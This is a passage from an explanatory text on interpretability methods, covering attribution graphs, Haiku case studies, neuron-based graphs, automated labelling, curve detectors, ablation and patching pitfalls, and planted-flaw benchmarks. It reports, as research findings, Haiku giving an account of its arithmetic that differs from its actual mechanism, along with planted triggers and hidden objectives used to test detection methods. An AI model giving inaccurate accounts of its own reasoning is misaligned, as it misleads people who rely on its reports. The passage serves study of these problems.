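Replacing every MLP layer's output with the transcoder's output gives a replacement model. The 18-layer model and its replacement had the same most likely next token on half of the test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure doesn't apply to text in general.

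### Holding the rest of the model fixed

A model that agrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt, in three steps:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from each earlier one. They then hold these patterns fixed.
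2. They also fix the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to keep its scale steady (normalisation).
3. At every layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version.

The error terms guarantee that the local model now gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way. Similarly, someone who gets a sum wrong by 2 can reach the right total by adding 2 at the end.

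Between one feature and the next, the only remaining operations are addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. The contribution of a source s to a target t is therefore

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation. The effective weight w(s→t) adds up all the routes from source to target that don't pass through another feature, whether along the residual stream or through the fixed attention. This is activation times gradient again, but for a direct connection only the target's own threshold can now make it misjudge a large change.

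In an attribution graph, edges show how much one node contributes to another. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely outputs. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold is applied.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's companion paper, applied the method to Haiku. When given an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model completed it with "Austin". It might have found the state and then its capital, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

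The researchers labelled each feature by reading texts that activate it and checking which output tokens it promotes. Some features respond to a word or concept, such as Texas. Others promote a particular output, and their labels begin with "say". The table gives invented numbers for a graph like theirs, with one feature for each label.

| Source | Target | Source activation | Effective weight | Contribution |
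|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas | 4 | 0.75 | **3.0** |
| Error term | Texas | – | – | **1.0** |
| Capital | Say a capital | 5 | 0.6 | **3.0** |
| Texas | Say Austin | 4 | 0.5 | **2.0** |
| Say a capital | Say Austin | 3 | 0.5 | **1.5** |
| Dallas | Say Austin | 4 | 0.125 | **0.5** |

"Say Austin" receives 4 points, including 2 from "Texas" and 0.5 directly from "Dallas". The direct edge skips the state. Lindsey and colleagues found both kinds of route in Haiku, so the model combined two-step reasoning with a more direct association.

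A real graph has far too many edges to read, up to millions even for a short prompt. To decide which to keep, a program converts each contribution into a share of the target's total, multiplies the shares along every path, and adds up the paths. The influence of "Dallas" on "say Austin" is 0.125 directly plus 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 through "Texas", or 0.5 in all. The error term has an influence of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, so an eighth of the route to the answer starts somewhere that nobody can interpret. If the matrix M holds all the shares, the sum over all paths is

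M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

The program either ignores minus signs or drops negative edges, so that opposing paths don't cancel. Its default settings remove about nine in ten nodes and lose about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

The graph may still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group those that play the same role in the prompt into "supernodes". In a prompt that called for the acronym DAG, three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts, but they could be grouped because only the word's first letter mattered. Grouping makes the graph readable, but it depends on someone's judgement of what matters.

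The graph describes the replacement model, so hypotheses drawn from it need testing on the original. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features in Haiku, the "Texas" features became less active, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, Haiku then output "Sacramento". This is better evidence for an intermediate step than the suppression results, because general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce California's capital. Similar swaps worked with places other than US states, but some needed stronger interventions.

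One reason the results of these experiments look cleaner than they might otherwise is that the researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their activation. In the invented graph, setting "Texas" to 0 still leaves "say Austin" with 2 points, while setting it to −4 leaves none. The stronger result depends on a state that doesn't occur in normal use, when a transcoder feature is never negative.

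The second is the choice of layers. A cross-layer feature adds to many layers, so researchers hold the MLP outputs at their edited values up to a chosen layer and let the model run normally from there. Direct effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues rely mostly on changes in the model's final output. They also fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects. But in the tests of the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues chose the range of layers that affected the output most, so those effect sizes are a best case.

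### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku activated features for possible rhymes before it began the second line of a couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku added a line ending in "rabbit". When they traced "rabbit" back through the graph, they found important features on the line break between the two lines. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". They had expected Haiku to select a rhyme only at the end of the line, since language models produce one token at a time.

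The researchers suppressed those two features and activated one for "green" at one token at a time. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. In 25 randomly chosen poems, activating a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the model end the line with that word 70 per cent of the time.

The features also affected the middle of the line. They contributed to the word "like", which set up the comparison with a rabbit, and suppressing "rabbit" changed the wording to suit "habit". This is the best reason to call the process planning, since a feature that only made "rabbit" more likely as the last word would not need to change the earlier words. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

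### How Haiku adds, and how it says it adds

For 36 + 59, the graph contains two main routes. In one, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which promotes sums ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues compare such features to entries in a lookup table. The other route estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get about 92. Together, the routes give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

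The lookup features are there for a mathematical reason. Before its threshold, a feature's value is a sum of one contribution from each number. If f(x, y) is that value for x + y, then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature that detected "the sum is 5" would need to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. If both exceed the threshold, at least one of the values on the right must exceed it too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore needs an intermediate step.

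Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" left the estimate of size mostly intact and changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. That result fits the graph, but by the same logic suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, and it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns.

The lookup feature was also active outside arithmetic, on citations of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, and predicting that year means adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is much better evidence of the feature's function than another sum would be, because few people would have looked for addition in a list of references.

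The researchers then asked Haiku how it had reached 95. Its reply described the method taught in schools: adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for the answer in that conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic separately. A graph shows only part of a computation, so it can't rule out a step resembling carrying. But Haiku's explanation left out the estimate of size, which interventions had shown to matter.

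The researchers could also check their labels for addition features, because they could plot each feature's activation for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that by reading only example texts, they had mislabelled several features, including a lookup feature that had seemed to mean "the sum ends in 5". Similar mistakes would be harder to find in features about refusal or deception, because nobody can list every relevant input.

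### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and describe the examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a representative sample.

Some failures come from the error terms. Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal. Such text was rare in the transcoder's training data, so the transcoder imitated the model badly. This makes it harder to study attempts to get round a model's safeguards, which often use unusual text.

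Others come from suppressed features, which the graph omits because it shows only active ones. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. To explain why the model invented an answer, a researcher would need to know why these "can't answer" features were inactive. Comparing a prompt about a famous person with one about a made-up name can reveal which features to add, but the researcher must already suspect that something is missing.

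The replacement model may also compute the right activations in a different way from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same changes in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match), but the discrepancies grew quickly over further layers. A short chain of features in a graph is therefore more trustworthy than a long one.

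### Explaining attention

Fixing the attention patterns makes the edges exact, but the graph then leaves out how the model computes those patterns, which is one of its main operations. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". A model will probably continue with "Sally", because it attends to the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph shows that "Sally" in the prompt contributed to "Sally" in the answer, but not why the model attended to that word.

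The gap is more serious in multiple-choice questions. When asked what year the Second World War ended, Haiku picked option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature for text following "(B)", which doesn't explain how the model recognised the right date. The researchers later found features that were active on correct options and confirmed through interventions that they mattered, but had to guess at much of the mechanism.

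Attention is harder to attribute because it depends on pairs of features. The score that determines how much one token attends to another is a sum of products:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ · kⱼ · uᵢⱼ

where qᵢ is the activation of feature i on the token that is attending, kⱼ is the activation of feature j on the token it may attend to, and uᵢⱼ is a fixed weight. With 235 active features on each token, there are about 55,000 pairs to consider for each attention head, and a model has many heads.

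*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath et al., 2025) addresses this problem through interactions between features, and *Bridging the Attention Gap* (Shu et al., 2026) proposes "complete" replacement models that also cover attention. But much current work still holds attention fixed, including newer systems for labelling graphs and for tracing image generators.

### From one prompt to many

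Each graph covers one prompt, and the features can change from one prompt to the next even when the computation seems the same. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during", and found no single feature active in all twelve. The transcoder had instead learned narrower features, for which "say during" was a useful group label.

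One way to get beyond single prompts is to study global weights, which don't depend on the prompt. The direct weight V from feature i to feature j measures how far the output of i points in the direction that activates j. But with millions of features sharing one residual stream, many have large weights between them by accident, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues therefore scaled each weight by how active the two features are together on real text:

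V′(i→j) = V(i→j) · E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

where E is an average over many examples. If two features never occur together, V′ is zero however large V is. This made the connections of a feature for naming games much easier to interpret. The same formula hides inhibition, though. If feature i always prevents j from becoming active, their activations never overlap and V′ is again zero, even though the connection may be essential.

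Global weights worked best on a narrow task. When restricted to features active on two-digit sums, they linked features for individual digits to lookup features and then to sums, much as the graph for 36 + 59 had. Later researchers have mostly combined evidence from many prompts instead. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues did this when they sorted each neuron's causes and effects into modes, and the first automated labelling system does it for groups of neurons.

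### Graphs built from neurons

Whether transcoders are necessary depends partly on how readable neurons are, which is disputed. Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders with transcoders trained separately for each layer, and with the model's own neurons after setting weak activations to zero. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than neurons on measures of accuracy and readability, and cross-layer transcoders did best.

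Cross-layer features also shorten the graph. For a prompt that drew an analogy between Zagreb and Copenhagen, the average path from the prompt to the answer was 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for separate transcoders. One path in the longer graph ran through seven features for Copenhagen, each reinforcing the next, and the cross-layer version merged them. The shorter graph leaves less to interpret, but if the original model builds up "Copenhagen" layer by layer, it misrepresents how the model works.

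*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds graphs from neurons instead. All the neurons run as usual, so there are no reconstruction errors to account for. The graph includes only neurons whose activation times gradient exceeds 0.5 per cent of the summed scores of the five most likely outputs. For gated neurons, the method halves the gradient so that the contributions of the two factors add up to their product, not twice their product.

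On the Dallas prompt, the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct formed recognisable groups. Setting a group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Setting a group for capital cities to zero made "Texas" the most likely answer. Setting neurons to zero is a milder intervention than setting them to negative values, as was done on Haiku, and "Austin" was still the most likely answer in the first case, perhaps because other routes to it remained.

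It therefore seems possible to recover at least this well-known circuit from neurons, without training a transcoder. The comparison by Ameisen and colleagues doesn't contradict that, because it tested how well a model runs without its weaker neurons. Using neurons means tracing longer paths, but the units are certainly part of the model.

### Labelling graphs automatically

Computing a graph has become much easier than understanding one. Anthropic has released an open-source library, *circuit-tracer*, which computes graphs, displays them in a browser and lets users set features to chosen values, according to its PyPI page. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and Goodfire, have replicated and extended the original work. But a person can take one to two hours to label and group the features of one graph.

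ADAG automates this by describing each neuron with estimates of how much each prompt token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to the logit of each likely output. Labels based only on the text nearest to a neuron's activation can miss distant causes and effects. Arora and colleagues found that nearby text explained neurons well only in the first three layers.

The program groups neurons whose input similarity and output similarity are both high. It combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean, 2uv/(u + v), which is low if either number is low. Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 score 0.18, whereas their ordinary average would be 0.5. Neurons with opposed effects on the output score 0, so the program doesn't group neurons that promote "Austin" with neurons that respond to the same words but suppress it.

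Language models then describe each group, and other models score the description by using it to predict the contributions. For groups from the Dallas circuit, the automatic descriptions scored 0.77 on inputs and 0.81 on outputs, compared with 0.78 and 0.65 for a human expert. However, the automatic scores are from the best of 20 attempts, which gave them an advantage.

Even a sensible label can lead researchers to expect the wrong effect. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt about mixed-up pills that led Llama to give harmful advice in 28 per cent of runs. Suppressing a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88 per cent, as its label suggests. Higher attribution to another group, labelled "medication safety deflection", was associated with fewer harmful answers across variants of the prompt, but setting that group to zero eliminated harmful answers.

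Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried a simpler approach. They had the language model GPT-5 mini describe each transcoder feature in a graph from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, then sort the descriptions into groups and tidy up the result. This cost about 5 to 60 cents per graph. They tested the program on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a state as the missing step and half with a country. It produced a group for the right state or country 97 times. In two of the other three cases, the program overlooked the relevant features, and in the third the graph contained none. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activation raised it.

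Patel and colleagues also compared the automatic groups with human ones on 15 graphs. Another model was given a group's description and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. It was right 67 per cent of the time for human groups and 81 per cent for automatic groups of similar size. This test favours the program, which had formed its groups by comparing the same kind of written description. When the model had to match groups with real passages of text, it scored 82 per cent for both kinds of group.

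The capitals task has a known structure and an obvious missing word. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to reveal the known mechanism. The program also ignores where a feature is active and which features contribute to which. In a more open search, the program annotated graphs for 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. A second model helped narrow these down to ten, and the researchers judged two interesting. In one, Gemma continued a sentence about a road following "the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the passage hadn't mentioned water, and with more words Gemma completed the name as "Fork of the Flathead River". For now, the pipeline looks more useful for finding prompts worth studying than for explaining them.

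### Image generators

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) also applied the method to FLUX.1 schnell, a diffusion model that makes a picture from a text prompt in four steps. They trained separate transcoders for the text and image parts of the model and gave each transcoder the current step as an input. Each graph explains the activation of only one feature at one step, rather than the whole picture.

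In 20 examples, text features and other sources in the text part supplied 89.9 per cent of the attribution at the first step and 5.4 per cent at the last. This suggests that the prompt matters mainly at the beginning. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72 per cent of pictures, while suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it.

Mazur and colleagues then used graphs to find out why the model often draws a red stop sign when asked for a white one, and to correct the fault. In the graph for a feature that responds to red areas, text features associated with stop signs contributed positively and features for "white" contributed negatively. The researchers suppressed the red feature and three of the associated text features, and did the same for seven other objects. The requested colour appeared in 82 per cent of pictures, compared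 with 36 per cent without intervention.

They also chose the three extra features without a graph, by picking those usually active at the same time as the red one. This gave the right colour in 77 per cent of pictures, which is not significantly worse, but it destroyed the object in 22 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for features chosen with the graph. The graph therefore helped mainly to avoid side effects, but not in every case. With a blue strawberry, the features chosen with the graph destroyed the fruit in all 30 pictures, presumably because the model recognises strawberries partly by their redness.

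These graphs are also incomplete. For features in the image part of the model, other features accounted for only 46 per cent of the value being explained. Another 30 per cent came from error terms, which here include contributions beyond the program's tracing limit.

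## Testing a claimed function

An attribution graph or a labelled channel gives a researcher a hypothesis about what a network computes. To support the hypothesis, the researcher has to use it to predict something new, such as how a unit will respond to unfamiliar inputs or what altering the network will do. The prediction also has to differ from a rival explanation's, because a test that both explanations would pass can't decide between them.

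*An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) gives the example of neuron 4b:409 in InceptionV1, which is strongly active on photographs of dogs' heads. It might detect dog heads, snouts, or a texture of fur that occurs only on heads. Its optimised images combine a snout, eyes and fur roughly in the layout of a head, which favours the first explanation. Edited photographs could test this further, because the three explanations predict different activations.

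| Edited photograph | If it detects dog heads | If it detects snouts | If it detects head fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snout on a plain background | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Head with the snout painted out | Moderate | None | Strong |
| Head with its parts rearranged | Weak | Strong | Strong |

More photographs of ordinary dogs would not help, since every explanation predicts a strong activation on them.

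### Ten neurons for curves

The most thorough test of this kind was done on ten neurons, called curve detectors, in one early layer of InceptionV1. Researchers at OpenAI expected to study them for a week but took months. Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence that the neurons detect curves.

Images optimised to activate these neurons always showed curves, even when the program rewarded differences between the images. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the activation, so the images are evidence that curves cause the neurons to activate.

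To see how one of the neurons behaved on photographs, Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing their activations. The patches came from the neuron's whole range. Those that activated it strongly were reliably curves in the expected orientation. But the neuron is active in only about 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly, so the researchers also weighted each level of activation a by how often it occurs:

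contribution = a · p(a)

For example, if an activation of 1 occurs in 10 per cent of patches and an activation of 20 in 0.5 per cent, each contributes 0.1. By this measure, clear and imperfect curves supplied 55 per cent of the neuron's output. The rest came from patches that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. The researchers used attribution to see what had activated the neuron in these patches, and found faint curves in many of them. Some labels were therefore probably wrong, but correcting them after seeing what the neuron responds to makes the claim easier to confirm.

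Many of the photographs that activated this neuron most strongly showed clocks. To check that it wasn't simply detecting clocks, the researchers drew plain curves of different sizes and orientations. Some raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. They also drew corners, which activated the neuron more strongly as they became rounder. A neuron that detected clocks or corners would not respond this way.

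They then rotated photographs that activated one of the ten neurons. That neuron's activation gradually fell, and the neuron for the next orientation became active instead. This supports the claim that the neurons are a family, each detecting the same shape at a different angle.

The remaining evidence comes from the connections. A curve detector takes input from 25 neighbouring positions, so a 5 × 5 grid of weights connects it to each earlier channel. When the earlier channel detects small curves of the same orientation, the large positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the detector adds up evidence for short pieces along a longer curve. Weights from channels for the opposite orientation are negative along the same curve. If the neuron also responded to something unrelated, such as text, another group of large weights might reveal it, but the researchers found no sign of one. As the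 first section mentioned, later neurons also use the detectors in a way that fits the claimed function.

### Writing the detectors by hand

If the researchers understood the curve detectors, they should have been able to build some. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes how they did so by setting all the weights by hand, without copying the originals. According to Olah, a small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers. These layers turn simple edges into lines, then lines into small curves, and finally combine lines and small curves into full curve detectors. The program could be short because most of the network's 50,000 or so weights repeat one pattern at different angles.

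The handmade neurons had about the same activations as the natural ones on drawn curves of various sizes and angles. This is strong evidence that the researchers had found a working algorithm for detecting curves. But the handmade detectors worked less well with colour and texture, so the researchers' account was missing part of what the natural neurons do.

Matching activations also can't show how well the rest of InceptionV1 would work with the replacement. That requires deleting the natural detectors, installing the handmade ones and measuring

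restored share = (accuracy with replacement − accuracy after deletion) / (original accuracy − accuracy after deletion)

If deletion lowered accuracy from 70 to 66 per cent and the replacement raised it to 69, the replacement would have restored 75 per cent of the lost accuracy. This share cannot be calculated from the comparison on drawn curves.

A handmade network is also poor evidence about a trained one if the two only share a task. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to write the weights of a classifier for handwritten digits in a single reply, without tools or access to the images. Astra designed a layer of detectors for strokes, loops and regions of ink, followed by a layer that matched them to versions of each digit. The classifier did much better than guessing, but worse than a simple method that averages the training images.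 A trained network of the same size reached 96.7 per cent accuracy. Even if Astra's network had matched that, it would only have shown that these detectors can do the job, and the trained network might do it another way. The curve study avoided this problem by comparing the handmade neurons directly with the natural ones.

### What remained unexplained

Olah and colleagues did not know what many of the smaller weights did, and could not rule out a rare second cause of activation. The curve-detecting neurons also respond slightly to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, and the researchers had several theories about why, but no clear favourite. Tiny changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations, which a simple account of curve detection wouldn't predict.

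Later work raised doubts about whether individual neurons are the right unit to study. The sparse autoencoder described earlier found further curve detectors at orientations between those of the neurons. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports that the neurons all read from one continuous curve manifold, a smooth space of activation patterns. On this view, the ten neurons are like ten marks on a dial. This fits the rotation experiment, but it means that a description of each neuron can pass every test and still leave out part of what the layer represents.

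*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that a popular copy of InceptionV1 handled one normalisation step slightly differently from the original, which significantly changed its behaviour. A researcher who failed to reproduce a result on that copy might wrongly have concluded that the original claim was false.

### Removing a unit

Ablation shows how the rest of the network behaves without a unit. Olah reports that when the OpenAI team removed a detector for dogs' heads and necks facing right, InceptionV1 misclassified animals that faced right. The result is informative because the damage was so specific, as it was with the edits that blinded the CoinRun agent to chosen hazards.

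Setting a unit to zero can put the network in a state that no real input produces. Suppose a unit's activation a is always between 8 and 12, and a later unit computes ReLU(9 − a). At a typical activation of 10, the later unit is inactive. Setting the activation to 0 raises the later unit to 9 and may ruin the output, although the later unit hardly matters in normal use. Researchers can substitute the unit's average activation, which works here. It works less well for a unit that is at 0 on half of inputs and at 20 on the rest, because its average of 10 never occurs. An activation taken from another real input is a value the unit can have, but no real input may produce it in combination with the other activations.

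Ablation can also make an important unit look unimportant. In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found three attention heads (separate parts of an attention layer) that copied "Mary" to the output. Removing all three reduced the model's preference for the right name by only about 5 per cent, because backup heads took over. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters, so the effect is not limited to very small models. When an ablation has little effect, researchers need to check whether other units became more active.

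### Patching and steering

Activation patching uses two inputs that differ in the property of interest. Suppose a model scores "Austin" 4 points above "Sacramento" on a prompt about Dallas and 2 points below it on one about Oakland. A researcher runs the Oakland prompt but replaces one unit's activation with its value from the Dallas prompt, and "Austin" now scores 2.5 points above "Sacramento". The patch has restored (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 75 per cent, of the difference between the two prompts.

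The result can depend on the direction of the patch. Suppose an answer requires either of two units to be active, and both are active on the first prompt but neither on the second. Copying one unit's activation from the first run into the second restores the answer completely, while copying one unit's activation from the second run into the first changes nothing, because the other unit is still active. If the answer requires both units, the first patch changes nothing and the second removes the answer. Patching in both directions is therefore worthwhile.

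Steering sets a unit or direction to a value the researcher chooses. It shows that the unit or direction *can* affect behaviour, but the chosen value may be far outside the normal range. The interventions on Haiku's attribution graphs had this weakness when they set features to negative values.

Patching a direction can mislead in a subtler way, which Makelov and colleagues described in 2023. Suppose neuron P is 1 on prompts about Dallas and −1 on prompts about Oakland but has no effect on the answer. Neuron Q affects the answer but is 0 on both kinds of prompt, so neither neuron can explain why the answers differ. A researcher then patches the direction that combines P and Q equally, replacing only that component of the Dallas run with its value from the Oakland run. The pair (P, Q) changes from (1, 0) to (0, −1). Q is now active, so the answer changes, but through a route that the network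 doesn't normally use. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the direction carries the name of the city. Patching P and Q separately would reveal the mistake, because neither patch would change the answer.

### A faster estimate and where it fails

Attribution patching avoids a separate run for every unit by estimating all the effects from one run on each input and one backward pass:

change in output ≈ (a_other − a_original) · ∂y/∂a

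This is activation times gradient with a second real input as the baseline, so it too can misjudge large changes.

In 2024 Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified two situations in which attribution patching misses important units, and proposed a corrected version called AtP*. One occurs when an attention head gives almost all its attention to one word. Suppose two words have attention scores of 10 and 0, so the softmax gives the first word 99.995 per cent of the attention. If a patch reduces the first word's score to 0, its share falls to 50 per cent. But attribution patching estimates a fall of only 0.05 percentage points, because the gradient at a score of 10 is so small. AtP* avoids this error by recalculating the softmax with the patched values.

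The other situation occurs when a unit has opposing effects through different routes. Suppose

y = a − ReLU(a)

where a affects the output directly and also through a later unit. At a = 5, the two routes cancel exactly and the gradient is zero, so attribution patching predicts that no patch will have any effect. Changing a to −5 actually lowers the output from 0 to −5, because the later unit switches off. AtP* repeats the backward pass with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time, then averages the sizes of the resulting estimates, so that opposing effects are less likely to hide each other. Kramár and colleagues also described how to test a sample of the remaining units to estimate the chance that an important one is still missing. Researchers who use either method to make a shortlist should still patch the units on it properly.

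### Testing a whole circuit

Researchers who identify a circuit claim that a small part of the network produces most of a behaviour, so a natural test is to ablate everything else. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) did this with circuits in CLIP, then gradually restored the other features, starting with the most active. With 3 per cent of the features retained, the model recovered about 50 per cent of the original logit. With 4 per cent, it recovered 98 per cent, compared with 22 to 24 per cent in three control conditions. When the researchers replaced the circuit with the same number of randomly chosen features, performance stayed near the level of total ablation, however many other features they restored.

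The circuit clearly contains something that a random sample lacks. But a random sample will include many features that are barely active, so a stricter test would compare the circuit with equally active features from outside it. The sudden rise between 3 and 4 per cent also means that a few features outside the claimed circuit are essential, and a complete explanation would have to include them.

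*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a stricter test than the usual one of ablating a unit and measuring the effect. If the hypothesis is that a unit detects only whether a sentence contains a number, then swapping in its activation from any other sentence with a number should make no difference. The method makes all the swaps that the hypothesis permits and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

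An average can hide a failure here too. Suppose a model has a loss of 1 on every input, and the swaps lower it to 0.5 on half of the inputs and raise it to 1.5 on the rest. The average is still 1, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score even though the swaps changed the model's behaviour on every input. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives two examples of this kind of cancellation and notes that it can occur when the original model has a fairly high loss. Comparing the model's outputs before and after the swaps on each input would reveal it.

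The scale of the score can also mislead. For a small model that checks whether brackets balance, one hypothesis recovered 72 per cent of the lost performance. The scrubbed model had a loss of 1.22, but a model that ignored its input and always gave a 26 per cent chance of balance would have had a loss of 0.573. A reader who saw only the 72 per cent figure would not know that the scrubbed model did worse than a constant guess. This comparison makes the hypothesis look worse than it is, because the scrubbed model remained very confident and so each mistake added a lot to the loss. Adjusting its confidence would probably bring the loss below 0.573.

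### Readable units that don't matter much

In 2018 Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether the units that are easiest to interpret are also the most important. They measured how selective each unit was for a class:

selectivity = (m_best − m_rest) / (m_best + m_rest)

Here m_best is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and m_rest is its average across all other classes. A unit with averages of 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. They then removed units from networks ranging from a small digit classifier to a 50-layer classifier trained on ImageNet. A unit's selectivity had little or no relation to how much its removal harmed the network, so a "cat neuron" was no more important than a unit with no clear interpretation.

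Later work qualified this result. Bolei Zhou and colleagues, also in 2018, found that removing a selective unit could greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes while hardly changing overall accuracy, much as removing the right-facing dog detector did. In 2020, however, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks in a way that discouraged selectivity. They reduced it by a factor of 2.5 in one small image classifier without any loss of accuracy, so the classifier's accuracy evidently didn't depend on its units being so selective.

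Selectivity for a class is only a rough measure of how easy a unit is to interpret. The curve detectors score badly on it because curves occur in photographs of almost everything. So although the experiments show that we can't infer a unit's importance from the clarity of its pictures, they don't show that understanding units is pointless.

### Readable features from random networks

A good label may not be evidence that the network has learned anything. In a 2025 study, revised in January 2026, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies of those models with randomised weights. They used language models to describe the features and score the descriptions. The scores were similar for the trained and randomised networks.

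A random network still passes on information about the words it receives, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to one particular word and gets an accurate label. The label describes something that is in the text regardless of training. Heap and colleagues found signs that features of trained networks were more abstract, but the usual scores didn't reflect this. Giving a trained network a different score from a random one is a minimum requirement for a method, like passing the randomisation test for saliency maps. A method that scores both the same hasn't yet produced evidence about what training achieved.

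Korznikov and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They left the model unchanged and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. Features from these partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well in tests that edited the model's behaviour.

### Planted flaws and other known answers

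Nobody knows all the functions in an ordinary network, so researchers can't tell how many a method has missed. They can instead plant a function in a network and check whether people using the method find it.

In 2023 Casper and colleagues planted 12 flaws in an ImageNet classifier. Some were triggered by a small patch, such as a smiley face, some by the style of the whole picture, and some by an ordinary object. For example, the classifier would label a photograph containing a fork as a cicada. The researchers tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained the triggers, which made the test easier, but the methods often failed to highlight the triggers. They also showed people images synthesised by seven methods, including feature visualisation, and asked them to pick the trigger from a list. Even with the best method, people missed about half of the triggers.

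These results predate the newer visualisation methods described earlier, which might do better. The task was also easier than a real inspection in one respect, because people choosing from a list know that a flaw exists and roughly what form it takes. (Researchers have since planted hidden objectives in language models, which the next section covers.)

Casper also set a harder challenge, in which he trained networks on labels produced by a secret rule and asked others to work out the rule. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* reports an answer for an image network, and Casper confirmed that it was correct. The solvers had backed up their explanation with interventions and causal scrubbing, so in this case the usual tests supported a true claim.

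The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) tests methods for finding units and circuits. It includes language tasks where researchers know which intermediate variables a solution should need. Methods that learned a direction from labelled examples were best at locating those variables, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons. Attribution-based methods were among the best at finding circuits, so they remain useful for making a shortlist despite the failures that Kramár and colleagues described.

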